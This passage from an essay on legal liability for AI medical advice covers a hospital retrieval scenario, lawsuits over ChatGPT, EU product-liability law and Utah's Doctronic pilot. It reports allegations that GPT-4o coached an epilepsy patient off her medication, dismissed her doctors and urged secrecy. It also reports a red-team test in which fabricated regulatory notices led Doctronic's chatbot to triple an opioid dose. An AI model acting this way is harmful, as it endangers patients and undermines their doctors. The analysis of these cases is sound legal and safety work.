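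*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) likewise argues that users, developers, institutions and societies share responsibility. When users lack the knowledge to judge an answer, it argues, more of the burden shifts to system design, including limits on retrieval and ways to inspect the sources. This suggests that more responsibility falls on the vendor and the hospital, but it doesn't establish how much each party bears.

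The weakness in the legal reply is that the patient may have a good claim against the vendor but no evidence to support it. He has no way of knowing that the tool retrieved the 2025 guideline, because the answer never mentioned it. The apparent gap in responsibility may then be a gap in the records, which is easier to fix.

The law may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The doctor could easily become one, since her name is on the prescription and the vendor's terms probably told her to verify every answer. The safety review from the Kenyan clinics suggests that a duty to verify does not guarantee that anyone will catch the error. Courts placed that duty on the lawyers in *Farris* and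 *Flycatcher*, but those lawyers could have read the cases before filing.

Models often refer people to an expert when their answers are challenged. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge the answers of 14 models. The models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice, 49% of those about legal advice and 6% of those about factual questions. This may be sensible when the person asking is a patient at home, but it is little help to a doctor questioning a dose the tool recommended. The experiment used no retrieved documents or clinical products, so the rate in a hospital tool could differ.

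The doctor should keep her duty, since she knows the patient and is the last person who can stop the prescription. A fairer rule would tie that duty to what the tool showed her. Because the tool displayed only one guideline, most of the responsibility belongs with the vendor and the hospital. Much of it would be hers if the tool had displayed both guidelines and she had ignored the newer one.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

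In the health-advice lawsuits against OpenAI, no hospital or doctor stood between the model and the patient, and OpenAI was both the developer and the vendor. The accounts of what ChatGPT did are allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, alleges that he uploaded his medical records to ChatGPT and that GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. When he reported dizziness and unstable blood pressure, the chatbot allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and to treat the problem as serious only after another eight to ten episodes.

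On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors thought immobility had probably caused it. He alleges that ChatGPT had told him hours earlier that tenderness in his groin was very likely harmless. He also alleges that its disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

Winters claims strict product liability and negligence over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of adequate warnings. He also argues that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Under California law, breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred can create a presumption of negligence that the defendant must rebut. He relies on two statutes. One is the long-standing ban on unlicensed medical practice, and a court would have to decide whether it covers a chatbot's developer. The other restricts AI systems that imply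 they are licensed professionals. OpenAI can readily argue that this second statute doesn't apply, because it took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports that Winters also wants the court to order OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o and suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'*. OpenAI also tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a sole source of truth. A court would have to weigh those general warnings against the specific advice Winters says he received.

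The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o helped her stop lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. Their central allegation, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, is that the chatbot wrote a schedule cutting her dose from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

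Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), which draws on a *New York Times* review of more than 270,000 messages, reports that Wan expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT allegedly described her doctors' advice as "risk aversion", suggested that she not tell them about the plan and praised her for declining a blood test. Her doctors and ChatGPT gave her conflicting advice, and the complaint accuses ChatGPT of discrediting the doctors.

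After Wan's death, the amount of lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest level considered effective. This supports the family's account of the cause, though sudden death can also occur in people who take their medicine. OpenAI could argue that Wan started the process herself, since she began to consider changing her medication after learning she would lose her job.

The family also relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower priority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and should have set one for prescription advice. A complete ban could also cause harm by stopping a chatbot from telling someone not to quit a drug suddenly. A narrower rule against writing a tapering schedule without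 the prescriber would avoid that problem.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older model. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is thought to have died, and says newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. It responded similarly to a suit over a fatal overdose, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Replacing a model may protect later users, but it does not settle who is liable for injuries that happened while the old one was available.

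The cases are at an early stage. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve ChatGPT lawsuits, mostly about suicide and delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there could soon be 50 or more. The Wan case joins the coordinated claims. OpenAI had not yet answered the Wan complaint in court when the case was first reported.

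Liability may depend largely on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in October that it isn't, in federal lawsuits over a mass shooting in Florida. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November the company argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's legal duty to warn the authorities about a violent patient. Those cases are not about medical advice. But if courts accepted both arguments more widely, an injured user could rely on neither strict product liability nor a professional standard, and would have to prove ordinary negligence.

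Lawyers disagree about the main precedent, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a teenager's suicide. Bosman, Park and colleagues, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, count it among signs that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both readings have some basis, because in 2025 the judge let product claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed, and the parties settled before any final ruling. Bad medical advice is hard to classify under that distinction, since a lawyer could call it either a design defect or an expressed idea.

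### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses part of this question. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial later modification can bring one under the new rules.

Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that builds an open-source model into a paid tool is not exempt.

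Information is still not a product, and the directive's preamble gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient in the scenario would therefore have little chance against the guideline's publisher under this law. His claim against the vendor should concern how the software selected and presented its sources, because the vendor could argue that the answer itself is only information.

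A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, its instructions, its ability to keep learning and its effect in combination with other products. A company that keeps control of its software through updates can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale. Unless national law excludes this defence, the vendor can argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though that would be hard to argue about outdated documents.

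The directive also addresses the patient's lack of evidence. If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury
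- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

If the tool was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes causation. If technical complexity makes a defect, a causal link or both excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the patient needs only to show that they are likely for the court to presume them. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

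The directive covers manufacturers, including makers of defective components, and in some cases importers and distributors. The model developer could therefore be liable along with the vendor. The hospital normally would not be liable unless it had substantially modified the tool outside the vendor's control. It is unclear whether adding guidelines would count as a substantial modification. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Someone who only loses money on bad investment or legal advice has no claim under the directive.

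The directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, patients generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as possible.

National negligence law still governs most claims against the hospital and the doctor. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier through its own disclosure rules and a presumption linking a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

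The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay affects liability because breaching a mandatory safety requirement can lead to the presumption of a defect. Until the duties apply, patients will have to show a breach of other requirements, such as those for medical devices, to use that presumption.

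### Software that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah has allowed software to take over part of the doctor's role. In January 2026 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

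If 250 reviews found no serious errors, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%. That is a loose limit for software that may renew many thousands of prescriptions.

An old prescription can also be a superseded source, so the software has to check whether it still applies. If the patient in the scenario had turned 80 since his last prescription, renewing it unchanged would repeat the same mistake.

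Responsibility is more concentrated than in the hospital, since one company supplies the tool and runs the service, and no clinician approves each decision in the autonomous phase. Doctronic has said its malpractice insurance covers the AI and holds it to the same standard as a doctor. The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but a court would still have to decide whether the renewal was negligent and who was liable. The state's agreement relaxes its own enforcement of licensing rules, which is different from protecting the company against patients' lawsuits.

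Mindgard, a security company, reported in March 2026 that it had used fabricated regulatory notices to make Doctronic's public chatbot triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin. This showed that the chatbot could treat a fake document as authoritative, but not that anyone could obtain such a prescription, because the pilot doesn't cover opioids. Utah's Medical Licensing Board later urged the state to suspend the pilot over the risk to patients.

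### Records that show why one source prevailed

Any of these legal systems would need evidence of what the tool did. In the hospital case, an investigator would need the following records.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The doctor's question and the patient data sent with it | Whether the tool had the patient's age |
| A dated copy or log of the corpus, including who added each document | Whether anyone had marked the 2021 guideline as replaced |
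| Every retrieved passage, with its rank and score | Whether the model received the 2025 passage or the ranking step dropped it |
| Any rules for choosing between sources | Whether the vendor had told the system to prefer newer versions |
| The full prompt, the model version and its settings | Whether someone else can repeat the test |
| The answer exactly as the screen displayed it | What the doctor could have known |
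| The links she opened, her decision and any reason she gave | Whether she checked the source |
| Earlier tests, complaints and software updates | What the vendor and hospital already knew |

Asking the model afterwards why it chose the 2021 guideline is a poor substitute, because the model would write a new, plausible explanation that might have nothing to do with how it produced the original answer.

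Investigators can learn more by repeating the query with one thing changed. Suppose the tool recommends the full dose in 80 of 100 runs with the documents in their original order, but in only 15 of 100 with the 2025 guideline first. Document order then explains much of the error, and the vendor was responsible for that order. If the results barely change until investigators add publication dates to the passages, the missing dates are the more likely cause.

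These tests require the same version of the model, which may no longer be available. For example, outsiders can no longer rerun Wan's conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A hospital could require its vendor to preserve old versions, or at least keep complete records of each answer.

A hospital would also need to keep its logs long enough to cover a possible claim. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, normally up to ten years after the product reached the market. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could therefore lose the evidence long before a patient made a claim. Because the logs contain medical information, the hospital would have to restrict access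 to them for as long as it kept them.
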